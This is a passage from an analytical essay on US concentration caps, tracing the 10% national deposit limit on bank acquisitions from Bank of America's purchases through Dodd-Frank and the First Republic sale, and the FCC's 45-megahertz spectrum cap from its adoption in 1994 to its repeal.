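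Other objectors wanted to exclude deposits in Puerto Rico and the US territories because these are not states. The Federal Reserve counted them, partly because a bank could otherwise expand there without limit. This reading is sensible, but it also enlarged the denominator, which helped the applicant in this case. The Act had not defined "United States", which hardly mattered while the largest bank held 3.7% of national deposits.

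Bank of America next bought MBNA, a credit card company with about $29 billion in deposits. American Banker's *How Deal for MBNA Altered One Market* reported that the two firms would together hold 10.2% of domestic deposits, based on the deposit insurer's figures for June 2005. Bank of America's own application put its share at about 9.995%. The bank paid depositors unusually high rates in the first half of the year but reversed course in September. Observers thought it was trying to get below the limit by the end of that month, much as Calder did, though the bank refused to discuss its pricing. The Federal Reserve approved the deal and put the combined share at 9.7%, according to CU Times (2006).

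If the observers were right, the cap briefly gave Bank of America, the country's largest deposit-taker, a reason to pay savers less, so that it would hold fewer deposits and could buy a competitor. This is an odd result for a rule meant to restrain large banks. It arises because the regulator checks a bank's share only when the bank seeks to make an acquisition, so a bank close to the limit has an incentive to reduce its deposits first.

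### The campaign to change the denominator

Bank of America could also ask Congress to change what the law counted. In late 2004 its chief executive, Ken Lewis, supported adding credit union deposits to the national total, though CU Times (2004) reported that he wasn't pressing for it. By January 2007, in what a spokeswoman called "educational outreach", the bank was circulating a position paper that suggested adding money market funds as well.

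The figures in American Banker's *B of A Said to Lack Allies for a Higher Deposit Cap* (2007) show how much the limit depended on what counted as national deposits. Bank of America had $584 billion in deposits and the 10% limit was then about $648 billion, so it could buy a bank with up to about $64 billion in deposits. Including credit unions would have raised the limit to $707 billion. Including both credit unions and money market funds would have raised it to $942 billion, enough for Bank of America to buy any bank in the country except JPMorgan Chase and Wachovia. This would have had the same effect as raising the cap to about 14.5% of bank deposits. The calculation does not add any money market funds that Bank of America ran to the bank's own share.

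If the cap's purpose was competition, there was a good case for dropping it. Most people and small firms choose among banks near them, so regulators assess competition in local markets. Bank of America and FleetBoston competed directly in only four of these, and none was highly concentrated after the merger. The cap is also far stricter than ordinary merger policy. Antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. If no bank has more than 10%, the score can't go above 1,000 (ten banks, each contributing 10 × 10). Under the Justice Department's guidelines, a market was highly concentrated only above 1,800, which Litan associates with shares of roughly 20%.

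Litan also argued that the cap pushed American banks into other businesses and abroad, while giving foreign banks an advantage in bidding for American ones. Bank of America similarly argued that if it couldn't buy a large domestic bank, a foreign one could, and that foreign banks might in time grow big enough to buy their American rivals.

Most of the cap's defenders had concerns other than competition in that sense. Kenneth Guenther, who spoke for independent bankers in 1998, said that "political power follows economic power". Litan replied that large companies usually face other large companies in Washington, and that groups with many small members often have more influence than any single firm. The dispute over the cap at least partly supports this reply, because small banks helped stop a change in the law that one of the country's largest banks wanted.

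Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the cap protected the insurance fund, which pays depositors when a bank fails. She suggested that a bank above 10% might have to pay higher premiums. But a bank with 11% of deposits poses the same risk to the fund whether it grew by buying other banks or by attracting customers. Her argument therefore supports limiting a bank's size, or charging for it, however the bank grew, but doesn't explain why the law should restrict only purchases.

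Small banks argued, more practically, that the cap kept them in business. In 1998 American Banker found one bank for every 4,629 residents in Iowa, which had a strict state cap, and one for every 14,381 in Michigan, which had none. The comparison is weak evidence, since a state that already had many small banks would also have had many bankers asking for a strict cap.

### Why Congress did not raise the limit

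Bank of America needed other banks to want the cap changed too, but none of the big ones did. Wells Fargo, with 4.6% of deposits, opposed any change and called the cap "an issue for one bank in the country". JPMorgan Chase could still buy any bank outside the top five. Brian Gardner, a policy analyst, thought Congress would pay attention only when four to six banks couldn't grow because of the cap. The head of the American Bankers Association said basically no one was interested.

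Because the cap applied only to purchases, its defenders also had an easy answer to the complaint that it punished success. Wells Fargo and the head of the community bankers' association both pointed out that Bank of America could still grow by attracting depositors. Defenders could not have given that answer if the cap had limited total size, and such a limit would probably have given several other large banks a reason to join the campaign.

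Unlike the television cap, which Congress made subject to periodic review in 1996, the 10% limit had no required review. This also helped the limit's defenders, who never had to show that 10% was better than 12%. Two leading Democrats on the banking committees were willing to study the question in 2007, but nothing obliged them to act. According to HuffPost, Lewis told his lobbyists to "back off" because he thought they had been too aggressive.

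Growth in other banks' deposits soon gave Bank of America some of the room it had wanted under the limit. Total deposits rose from $5.33 trillion at the end of 2003 to $6.828 trillion in June 2007, which raised the 10% limit by about $150 billion. Despite the MBNA purchase, Bank of America's share had fallen to 9.01%. In September 2007 it got permission to buy LaSalle, a Chicago bank whose $59.1 billion in deposits brought its share back up to 9.88%.

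Bank of America had also recently bought a stake in Countrywide, a mortgage lender that owned a thrift. Counting Countrywide's deposits toward the 10% limit would have left less room for LaSalle. The Federal Reserve excluded them in its LaSalle order (*Legal Developments*, 2007) because the shares carried no votes and gave Bank of America no control, so the thrift was not an affiliate under the Act. Bank of America bought all of Countrywide in 2008.

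## Spectrum, 1994 to 2003: a fixed limit adopted, raised and repealed

In 1994, the year Congress limited banks to 10% of national deposits, the FCC set a fixed cap on the spectrum that one mobile carrier could hold. The FCC could explain its number much better than Congress could explain the 10%, but the cap lasted only about eight years.

### Why a carrier might buy spectrum it doesn't need

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls and data. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license frequencies, usually by giving one firm exclusive use of a band in a given area. Bands are measured in megahertz, and a wider band can carry more traffic. A carrier that runs short can't make more spectrum, though it can fit more traffic into what it has by building more towers or installing better equipment.

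A new competitor therefore needs a licence before it can build a network. If existing carriers hold all the licences, it has to persuade one of them to sell. This gives existing carriers a reason to buy more spectrum than they need. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to a newcomer, whose arrival would cost the only existing carrier $150 million in profits. The existing carrier would gain by outbidding the newcomer, even if it left the frequencies idle.

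The incentive to keep a new rival out is weaker when there are several existing carriers. If a rival's entry would cost three carriers $50 million each, none would pay $100 million alone to prevent it, even though together they would save $150 million. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), the published summary of its decision to end the cap, describes this free-rider problem. The FCC had no evidence by then that carriers were hoarding spectrum to keep rivals out, though it thought they might. The danger was probably greater in 1994, when most places had only two mobile carriers.

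### A quarter of 180 megahertz

Those two carriers held the area's cellular licences. The FCC was about to auction licences for personal communications services (PCS), a newer kind of mobile phone service. It also expected competition from specialised mobile radio, which businesses had mostly used to dispatch vehicles. It already had separate limits for some combinations of these services. In June, for example, the FCC (1994) let a cellular carrier buy up to 10 megahertz of PCS spectrum in its own area, or up to 15 after January 1, 2000. Later that year it added an overall cap of 45 megahertz across all three services.

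The FCC concluded its first review of the cap with an order, *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review Spectrum Aggregation Limits for Wireless Telecommunications Carriers* (1999), which recounts the original reasons for the cap. Carriers with enough spectrum, acting alone or together, could shut out efficient competitors, reduce the quality of service or raise prices. A cap would stop them from "artificially withholding capacity from the market" and help spread licences among more owners. It would also be simple to apply, and the FCC called it a "minimally intrusive means" of keeping the market competitive.

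The cap covered about 180 megahertz in each area: 25 for each of the two cellular licences, 120 for PCS, and the roughly 10 megahertz of specialised mobile radio that the rule counted. A carrier at the cap would hold a quarter of the total, so at least four carriers would have to share it. The FCC set out a fuller economic case for the cap in 1996, after a federal appeals court told it to reconsider the separate limit on cellular carriers' PCS holdings. It then dropped the separate PCS limits and relied on the overall cap.

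The FCC could use this reasoning to test other limits. In 1999 the carrier Omnipoint proposed a cap of 70 megahertz, and a group of rural carriers proposed 90 if the FCC wouldn't abolish the cap. The table shows how concentrated a market of 180 megahertz could become under each limit. The last column gives the concentration score that antitrust officials use for bank mergers, calculated here from shares of spectrum.

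| Cap (megahertz) | Share of 180 | Most concentrated division | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25% | Four carriers with 45 each | 2,500 |
| 55 | 31% | Three with 55 and one with 15 | about 2,870 |
| 70 | 39% | Two with 70 and one with 40 | about 3,520 |
| 90 | 50% | Two with 90 each | 5,000 |

The FCC rejected a limit of 90 megahertz because it could bring back the two-carrier market that PCS was meant to end. It rejected a limit of 55 megahertz for most areas because a fourth carrier with only 15 megahertz might not be a serious competitor.

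It is unclear why the minimum should be four carriers. A score of 2,500 was well above the Justice Department's threshold of 1,800. The FCC also cited a theoretical model by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a cartel is certain with up to four competitors, but has a probability of 22% with five and about 1% with six. The FCC didn't claim that the model fully described mobile phones, but on that model four carriers were too few. Guaranteeing six would have required a cap of 30 megahertz.

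The choice of four competitors was also a judgement, but anyone who disagreed with the 45 megahertz cap could choose a different number and work out a new cap from it, which was not possible with television's 39% cap.

### When a partner's licences counted

If a carrier owned 20% or more of another licence holder, all of that firm's spectrum in the same area counted toward the carrier's cap. Suppose a carrier called Tarn has a 25-megahertz cellular licence and buys 20% of a firm with a 30-megahertz PCS licence in the same city. Tarn's total becomes 55 megahertz, over the cap. If Tarn bought only 19% and had no other ties to the firm, its total would stay at 25 megahertz.

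The FCC counted non-voting shares as well as voting ones, whereas the Federal Reserve left Countrywide out of Bank of America's total partly because the bank's shares in Countrywide carried no votes. Loans didn't count, and options counted only once exercised. Small businesses and rural telephone companies could own up to 40% of another firm before its spectrum counted towards their limit. The FCC generally treated two licences as overlapping if at least 10% of the people in a PCS licence area also lived within the other licence's service area.

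A company that managed another carrier's system was also treated as holding its spectrum if the contract let the manager determine or significantly influence its services or prices. Joint marketing agreements that affected prices or services counted too. The FCC had this rule in place by 1994, nine years before it began to count a radio station toward the limit of a rival that sold its advertising.

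AT&T and another carrier, Triton, wanted the FCC to count a firm's spectrum toward an investor's cap only if the investor controlled the firm. They argued that the 20% rule made it harder to raise money for new networks. The FCC replied that a minority stake can weaken competition even if the investor has no say in the business. If a carrier owns 30% of a rival, it gets back 30 cents of every dollar of profit the rival makes from the carrier's former customers, so it has less reason to compete for them.

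A control test would also have required the FCC to investigate many individual relationships. The FCC had already set the threshold much higher than the 5% it used in broadcasting, because mobile networks needed a lot of capital and early licensing settlements had left many investors with partial stakes. In 1999 it raised the threshold to 40% for passive institutional investors.

The cap also covered deals that the FCC could not otherwise review. The FCC could review licence transfers only when control changed hands, so without the cap or a similar rule, only antitrust law would have restricted one cellular carrier from buying a large minority stake in the other.

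### Why the FCC kept the cap in 1999

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the FCC to review the spectrum cap every two years and to repeal or modify it if "meaningful economic competition" had made it unnecessary. A similar review later undid television's 35% limit. The carriers' trade association also asked the FCC to stop enforcing the cap.

The market showed many signs of competition. Prices were falling, and some cities had as many as seven carriers with their own networks. Newcomers won more than 45% of new subscribers in the second half of 1998. But the two original cellular carriers still had about 86% of subscribers nationwide at the end of that year. In 188 of the 203 largest markets, they had at least 70%.

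The FCC thought carriers could reduce competition if they started buying each other. It also doubted that new rivals could quickly replace those that disappeared, since entrants would need spectrum, money and tower sites. It argued that in a growing industry, a loss of competition might slow the fall in prices rather than raise them.

Economists working for Bell Atlantic told the FCC that three carriers were enough. In their data, prices fell a lot when a third carrier arrived but little or not at all after a fourth and fifth. A trade association that wanted to keep the cap submitted a study by the Yankee Group, a research firm, which found that later arrivals also lowered prices. In New York, the average price per minute fell 18% after the first PCS carrier joined the two cellular ones, and another 30% after the second. The FCC sided with the Yankee Group and added that a fourth or fifth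 carrier might improve service even if it didn't lower prices.

Carriers also said the cap would delay third-generation (3G) services, which would offer faster mobile data. RCR Wireless' *FCC Keeps Spectrum Cap for Urban Markets* quoted Thomas Wheeler, the trade association's head, saying that Americans would wait longer for these services than Europeans and Asians. The FCC found this claim too general because nobody had shown how much spectrum 3G would need or when. It also noted that few carriers were near the cap and none had asked for a waiver to launch 3G. The FCC invited carriers to apply for waivers and promised to release more spectrum.

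The FCC therefore kept the cap at 45 megahertz in most of the country but raised it to 55 in rural areas, where it did not expect many separate networks to be viable. The higher cap allowed a cellular carrier with 25 megahertz to combine with a PCS carrier with 30. The two cellular carriers together had only 50 megahertz and could also have merged under this cap, so the FCC kept a separate rule against that.

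The FCC also argued that a fixed limit was better than case-by-case review. Bidders would know in advance how much spectrum they could buy, and the FCC wouldn't have to investigate every bidder or rerun an auction if the winner held too much. The FCC considered lifting the cap only in markets with enough competitors, but feared that companies would rush to merge, because the first deal in each market might be approved and leave too few competitors for a second.

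Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a commissioner who dissented in part, wanted to abolish the cap and leave mergers to the Justice Department. He pointed out that the FCC had loosened the rule in the areas with the least competition. Michael Powell, who became FCC chairman two years later, had expected repeal or at least an expiry date. He supported the order because the FCC promised more spectrum, waivers and another review, though he admitted that waivers would make the "bright line a little blurry".

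### Why the FCC repealed it in 2001

The next review began in January 2001. In his concurring statement, Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth (2001) called the cap a "drastic regulatory remedy" in search of a problem. The new Bush administration agreed, and Nancy Victory, who headed the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, urged the FCC to repeal the cap completely and immediately.

On November 8, 2001, the commissioners voted 3–1 to end the spectrum limit. The FCC (2001) announced that the limit would rise to 55 megahertz everywhere and end on January 1, 2003. The higher limit would help carriers that were short of capacity in the busiest cities, and the delay would give the FCC time to prepare for case-by-case review.

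Competition had grown since 1999. By the end of 2000, 75% of Americans lived in a county where at least five carriers offered service, although some covered only part of the county. Concentration in the 25 largest markets, measured by subscribers, had fallen by an average of 15% to 25% in two years. Mobile phone prices fell 12.3% in 2000, while overall consumer prices rose 3.4%.

But the FCC still considered the shortage of spectrum a significant barrier to new carriers, at least in cities. Over half of rural counties had two carriers or fewer. The FCC also acknowledged that the industry met many of the conditions under which firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement, although it had no evidence that carriers were doing so.

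In 1999 the FCC asked whether carriers would undo the gains in competition if it lifted the cap. In 2001 it put more weight on the gains, and on its ability to stop harmful mergers case by case. It called the cap an overbroad limit that might block deals that were good for the public. By then the market had changed, and the FCC had a new chairman who had wanted a way out of the cap in 1999.

The test in the 1996 Act also meant that any competition the cap helped create became the reason to repeal it. The law let the FCC consider whether competition still depended on the cap, but carriers could not easily show what would happen without it.

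In his dissent, *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps (2001) wrote that almost every wireless leader he had spoken to said the cap had contributed to the industry's success. He said that carriers were below the cap in almost every market, and that the FCC could raise it or grant waivers where they had reached it. He thought that for some supporters, repeal was "more about corporate mergers than it is about anything else". He also expected the delay until 2003 to make little difference, because companies would need that time to arrange their deals.

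*FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream had all reached the 45-megahertz limit in several markets. This supports a higher limit or waivers in those markets, as Copps suggested, but is a weak reason to abolish the cap everywhere.

### How a fixed cap ages

A fixed cap tightens as the total spectrum grows. If regulators have released T megahertz and no carrier may hold more than C megahertz, each carrier's share can be at most C ÷ T, and it takes at least T ÷ C carriers to hold all the spectrum. The last two rows of the table show what the old caps would mean today if they covered all the spectrum that the FCC now considers suitable for mobile service.

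| Year | Total (megahertz) | Cap (megahertz) | Largest share | Fewest carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about 180 | 45 | 25% | 4 |
| 2001, after the increase | about 180 | 55 | 31% | 4 |
| 2026, with the 1994 cap | 1,123 | 45 | 4% | 25 |
| 2026, with the 2001 cap | 1,123 | 55 | 5% | 21 |

If the 1994 cap of 45 megahertz still applied, it would take about 25 separate networks in the same area to use all of today's mobile spectrum, and no country is likely to want that many. Keeping the cap at its original quarter share would now mean setting it at about 281 megahertz. According to the FCC, AT&T could hold as much as 405 megahertz in one place after the deal approved in May 2026, nine times the 1994 cap.

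The share is also still shrinking. *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), the FCC's July order on its next big auction, would add 160 megahertz. That would bring the total to 1,283 megahertz, of which 45 megahertz is 3.5%.

But this problem had barely begun when the FCC voted to repeal the cap. The total was still about 180 megahertz in 2001, because the next bands were at least several months from auction. Demand, however, had grown. The number of mobile subscribers rose by 584% between 1993 and 2000, so a carrier with the same 45 megahertz might have to serve nearly seven times as many people. Digital equipment offset some of this growth by fitting more calls into each megahertz.

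Carriers could also foresee that if new bands counted toward the cap, a carrier already at 45 megahertz in a city couldn't buy any of them there. In 1999 the FCC had promised to decide, each time it released spectrum, whether to count the new band and how far to adjust the cap. If it left new bands out, carriers could have bought as much of them as they liked. Counting them without raising the cap would have limited each carrier to a smaller share of the total. The FCC would have had to keep revising the cap to keep it useful, and each revision would have brought a new dispute. If the cap had instead been a 25% share of spectrum, the FCC would have had to decide only which bands to include.

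### From six national carriers to four

When the FCC voted to end the cap, the country had six national carriers: AT&T Wireless, Cingular, Nextel, Sprint, Verizon and VoiceStream. Supporters of repeal didn't expect a rush of mergers. Powell had written in 1999 that finding a willing seller, raising money and combining different technologies would make consolidation difficult. eWeek's *Tipping the FCCs Cap* argued that the biggest carriers' networks were "too well built-out to imagine any of them combining or disappearing".

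Less than two years after the cap expired, Cingular bought AT&T Wireless for about $41 billion. Sprint and Nextel merged in 2005. The FCC reviewed both deals case by case, using a spectrum screen to identify markets for closer study. The deals left four national carriers: Cingular, Verizon, Sprint Nextel and T-Mobile (formerly VoiceStream). By 2026 there were three.

The old cap wouldn't necessarily have stopped these mergers, because a carrier could operate across the whole country as long as it held no more than 45 megahertz in any one area. But AT&T Wireless had been at that limit in several markets in 2001. Wherever it still held 45 megahertz, even a 55-megahertz cap would have left a buyer room for only 10 megahertz of its own. Cingular would have had to sell spectrum in those markets or give up the deal.

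The FCC had justified the 45-megahertz cap as a way to guarantee at least four carriers in each area. The mergers of 2004 and 2005 reduced the number of national carriers to four, though smaller regional carriers also competed in many places. The number of national carriers later fell to three, below the minimum that the cap had been designed to protect.

It is much harder to tell whether customers paid more as a result. The competing studies from 1999 imply different answers. If Bell Atlantic's economists were right that a fourth and fifth carrier hardly affected prices, going from six carriers to four should have raised prices little. The Yankee Group's results suggest that losing a fifth carrier could raise them. But both studies looked at carriers entering local markets, and a merger may not reverse the effects of entry. A merged carrier keeps both firms' spectrum and towers, which may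 lower its costs.

Recent prices don't settle the question either. The FCC cites industry figures showing that unlimited plans became 35% cheaper in five years, after inflation, and prepaid plans more than 51% cheaper. It also reports that carriers have invested billions of dollars in one newly released band. This is good evidence that prices can still fall and carriers can still invest in a market with three national carriers. But the FCC gives much of the credit to nearly 600 megahertz of spectrum that it freed up between 2017 and 2020. By its own argument in 1999, mergers could do harm by making prices fall more slowly than they would have with more carriers.

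Official data do show prices falling more slowly. Wireless service prices dropped 3.6% in the year to March 2026, according to the FCC, compared with 12.3% in 2000. Mergers could explain part of the difference, but so could the industry's age, since a new service often has more room to cut costs than one that nearly everybody already uses.

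## Banking, 2008 to 2026: rescue exceptions, growth and a second limit

In September 2007 Bank of America was slightly below the 10% limit on national deposits. By the end of the year its share was 10.04%, so it could no longer buy a bank outside its home state unless that bank was failing. Regulators still approved two more large purchases by Bank of America in 2008. That year they also let JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each buy a weakened rival, which brought both banks to about 10%.

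| Purchase in 2008 | Buyer's share before | Buyer's share after | Why the limit did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America buys Countrywide | 10.04% | 10.91% | Countrywide owned a thrift, not a bank |
| JPMorgan buys Washington Mutual | about 7.4% | about 10% | Washington Mutual had failed |
| Wells Fargo buys Wachovia | 4.1% | 10.12% on June figures, about 9.9% on later estimates | Total deposits had grown since June |
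| Bank of America buys Merrill Lynch | 10.8% | 11.9% | Merrill owned a thrift and an industrial loan company, not a bank |

### Four purchases in a crisis

The 1994 Act restricted purchases of banks. Countrywide, which Bank of America was buying, owned a thrift, or savings association, which takes deposits as a bank does but has a different kind of charter. About 770 people and organisations commented on the deal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association and Other Nonbanking Activities* (2008), and some argued that it would break the deposit limit. The Federal Reserve replied that the limit did not apply to the purchase of a savings association.

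This gap was odd because the Federal Reserve counted thrift deposits when it calculated a buyer's share. It meant that the order of purchases mattered. Bank of America reached 9.88% by buying LaSalle, a bank, in 2007, and then bought Countrywide. If it had bought Countrywide first, adding LaSalle would have taken its share to almost 10.8%, and the Federal Reserve would have had to refuse the LaSalle purchase.

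Bank of America used the same gap to buy Merrill Lynch, a brokerage firm with $77.8 billion in deposits. Merrill held these in a thrift and an industrial loan company, a type of state-chartered lender that banking law also didn't treat as a bank. The Federal Reserve said in its *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association* (2009) that Merrill's deposits would count toward Bank of America's deposit total if it later applied to buy a bank.

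Congress had written the failing-bank exception for cases like JPMorgan's purchase of Washington Mutual. In September 2008 the thrift regulator closed Washington Mutual, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sold it to JPMorgan. The FDIC put the failed bank's deposits at $188 billion, about 2.6% of the national total. The *American Banker* article "For Fed, Deposit Cap is No Barrier for Wells Deal" reported that the purchase took JPMorgan to the 10% threshold, which implies that it held about 7.4% before. The sale cost the insurance fund nothing, and even depositors with more than the insured amount lost no money. Under a strict limit with no exception, the FDIC would have had to find another buyer during a panic.

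Whether Wells Fargo could buy Wachovia under the 10% cap depended on how much national deposits had grown. At the end of June 2008, Wells Fargo had $298.2 billion in deposits and Wachovia had $429.6 billion, out of $7.195 trillion nationwide. The Federal Reserve (2009) calculated their combined share as 10.116%, which was over the limit. But the law applied to the share "upon consummation" of the deal. The two banks had $731.1 billion between them by the end of September, so the deal would comply if the national total had reached $7.311 trillion, 1.62% more than in June. The Federal Reserve had evidence that national deposits had grown by more than 3% since then. Wells Fargo also promised to shed any excess deposits by the end of the year.

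The estimate was reasonable because investors were moving money from money market funds into banks. Bank of America had suggested in 2007 that Congress add those funds to the national total, and during the crisis some of that money entered the total without a change in the law.

But the Federal Reserve had become more flexible about evidence. In approving the FleetBoston purchase in 2004, it relied on the latest quarterly reports from all banks. In 2008 those reports put Wells Fargo over the limit, and the Federal Reserve relied instead on estimates of the next quarter's figures. Ronald Janis, a banking lawyer, told American Banker that the Federal Reserve would have had a bigger problem if the deal had taken Wells Fargo to 20%. A regulator may therefore be flexible with a firm slightly over a cap but still stop one that is far over it.

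By late 2008 the limit seemed politically vulnerable. Bank of America had lacked allies in 2007, but now three of the country's largest banks were at or near 10%. Douglas Landy, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, said repeal "absolutely should be on the table" because the government was asking these banks to rescue others and might need them to do so again.

### The Dodd-Frank changes

Congress instead tightened the 10% deposit limit after the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended it to interstate purchases of any insured depository institution, including thrifts and industrial loan companies. If this rule had existed in 2008, Bank of America could have bought Countrywide only if regulators had classed Countrywide's thrift as failing. The same restriction would have applied to buying Merrill, unless Merrill had first disposed of its deposit-taking businesses.

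The banks that wanted more room to grow in 2008 were also the ones whose size most worried the public after the crisis. This is probably why more banks reaching the limit didn't lead to the repeal campaign observers had expected.

Dodd-Frank also created the separate 10% limit on liabilities. Deposits alone were a poor guide to the damage a firm could do by failing. Merrill, for example, had about $875 billion in assets but only 1.1% of the country's deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2021), the limit covers mergers and acquisitions by banks, thrifts, their parent companies, foreign banking organisations and other financial firms that regulators have singled out for closer supervision. Unlike the deposit limit, it also applies to purchases within a firm's home state.

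The law has its own definition of liabilities:

Liabilities = risk-weighted assets − regulatory capital

Regulatory capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects how likely regulators think the asset is to lose value because a borrower defaults. The bank then adjusts the total for items it has deducted from its capital.

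Suppose a bank called Dunmore has $1 trillion in business loans weighted at 100%, $800 billion in mortgages weighted at 50%, and $700 billion in US government bonds weighted at zero. Its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion + $400 billion, or $1.4 trillion. If it has $200 billion in capital and no adjustments, its liabilities under the formula are $1.2 trillion, although it owes $2.3 trillion.

The total for July 2026 to June 2027 is $23,847,731,488,000, according to Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026), a listing of the official announcement. The 10% limit is therefore about $2.385 trillion. Dunmore has 5.0% of the total, so it could buy a firm with up to about $1.185 trillion in liabilities.

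The formula encourages a firm near the limit to raise more capital or hold safer assets, since either would lower its calculated liabilities. But its risk weights mostly reflect the risk that borrowers won't repay. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its long-term bonds, many of which had low risk weights because they were government-backed. A large bank with similar assets could have low calculated liabilities for its size and still be fragile.

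The denominator is harder to dispute than the one in the Wachovia case. The Federal Reserve averages the industry totals for the two previous year-ends and publishes the result by July 1. That figure then stays fixed for a year.

The total has also grown slowly. The ABA Banking Journal reported the first total in 2015 as about $21.63 trillion, and the limit has risen by only around 10% in the 11 years since. A share cap works much like a fixed cap when its denominator grows this slowly, because a firm that expands at even a modest pace uses up its room under the cap.

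Congress asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel mainly of the heads of federal financial regulators, to study the new limit's likely effects. In 2011, before the rule took effect, the council predicted that the limit would make the financial system more stable by preventing the largest firms from growing through mergers. This prediction is hard to test because firms rarely propose mergers that they know the law forbids.

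### The sale of First Republic

Dodd-Frank left the exceptions for failing banks in place, and JPMorgan used one in May 2023 to buy First Republic, the second-largest bank to fail in US history. Without the exception, the 10% limit on deposits would have blocked the deal. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the House in a speech printed in the Congressional Record that JPMorgan took on nearly $230 billion in assets and $103 billion in deposits, and that the FDIC agreed to absorb 80% of credit losses. Several midsized banks had also tried to buy First Republic.

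JPMorgan's advantage came from the exception combined with another law. When a bank fails, the FDIC must choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least, unless the government finds that doing so would threaten the wider financial system. Suppose a regional bank's offer would cost the fund $5 billion and an offer from the country's largest bank would cost $4.9 billion. The exception lets the largest bank bid, and the least-cost duty then requires the FDIC to accept its offer, even if the FDIC thinks avoiding more concentration is worth the extra $100 million.

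French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, said in the same debate that the least-cost duty came out of the bank failures of the 1980s. The government had kept some failing banks open, which increased the losses. Hill thought the duty was good policy, but said that the largest banks had "a disproportionate ability to bid $1 more" and win. They can probably outbid others because they have cheaper funding, more capital and more overlapping costs to cut.

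Critics objected to what JPMorgan received and to what it did afterwards. Lynch said the bank had quickly announced plans to close a quarter of First Republic's 84 branches and that about 1,000 employees had lost their jobs. Senator Elizabeth Warren was also angry about the sale, according to American Banker's *Bipartisan agreement emerges on bank resolution reform*.

But the sale added little to JPMorgan's share, because First Republic held well under 1% of national deposits, while Washington Mutual had held 2.6%. And if JPMorgan's offer was the cheapest for the insurance fund, selling to another bidder would have cost more, and other banks would have had to cover the difference through their premiums. The case for changing the rules rests more on future failures than on this one, because if the largest bidder usually wins, each crisis will add to its share.

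### Bills to change the rescue rules

Lynch's Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act would make the exception much harder to use. The exception now applies if the bank for sale is failing or the FDIC is assisting the deal. Under the bill, regulators would also need "clear and convincing evidence" that the deal was necessary to prevent serious economic or financial harm. They could not use the exception if the FDIC had a qualified bid from a company that would remain within the limit. To qualify, the bidder would have to be well capitalised and well managed, and the resulting bank would have to be well capitalised.

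The bill would also exclude from the least-cost calculation any bid that would break a concentration limit. Without this change, the FDIC might have to reject a smaller bank's bid as too expensive while being unable to accept the larger bank's bid. Regulators would have to explain each use of the exception to Congress within 30 days and publish the explanation.

If this bill had been law in 2023, one of the midsized bidders could probably have blocked JPMorgan's purchase of First Republic. The bill's main weakness is that it sets no minimum price for a qualified bid. A regional bank that knew it was the only qualified bidder could make a low offer, and the insurance fund would pay the difference. The FDIC could reject the offer if liquidating the failed bank would cost less, but liquidation could also be very expensive.

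The committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0 in December 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act*, and the House passed it on July 14, 2026. To become law, it would also have to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

A bill from Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, would let the FDIC waive the least-cost duty when following it would make the largest banks bigger. The FDIC could then decide how much to pay for a less concentrated industry, whereas Lynch's bill would exclude the largest bank whatever the cost. Flood's bill avoids the problem of a very low qualified bid, but it relies on officials being willing to spend more from the fund during a crisis, when selling to the biggest bank may look safest. The committee also approved Flood's bill unanimously.

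Both ideas also appear in a larger bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act. The version introduced in January 2026 included an exception to the least-cost duty. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026) also had a section called "Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness".

The same package would make ordinary mergers easier, especially those that create banks with less than $10 billion in assets, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* (2026) explains. An earlier proposal, the Bank Competition Modernization Act, would require regulators to consider credit unions and other lenders when they assess competition. Bank of America made a similar argument in 2007, but about the denominator of the 10% limit rather than the competition review. Congress seems more willing to help small banks merge than to let the largest ones buy more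 banks.

### The freeze on Wells Fargo

None of these limits stops a bank from growing by attracting customers or making loans, but one that the Federal Reserve placed on Wells Fargo in 2018 did. The Fed imposed it after the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The cap lasted seven years and barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called this an "unprecedented punishment".

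The freeze was a fixed cap on Wells Fargo's total assets, so it limited growth from purchases, new loans and customer deposits alike. The Federal Reserve could enforce it without waiting for a merger application, because large banks already report their assets every quarter. Once the bank was at the limit, it had to shrink one part of its business to expand another.

In April 2020, as in 2008, a regulator loosened a size limit when it needed a large bank's help. The Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo exclude loans made under emergency pandemic programmes from its asset cap, because the cap would otherwise have restricted lending to small businesses when the government wanted more of it.

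The freeze was costly for Wells Fargo, though no single figure measures the full cost. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reported that parts of the order had held back several lines of business. The bank's shares jumped when the freeze ended, which suggests investors expected higher profits without it. In March 2026, nine months after the freeze ended, Wells Fargo (2026) reported about $2.1 trillion in assets, only around 8% more than at the end of 2017. JPMorgan's assets roughly doubled over a similar period, from about $2.5 trillion to nearly $5 trillion. Wells Fargo's scandals and management problems might have slowed its growth anyway, but the gap between the two banks is large enough that the freeze probably explains much of it.

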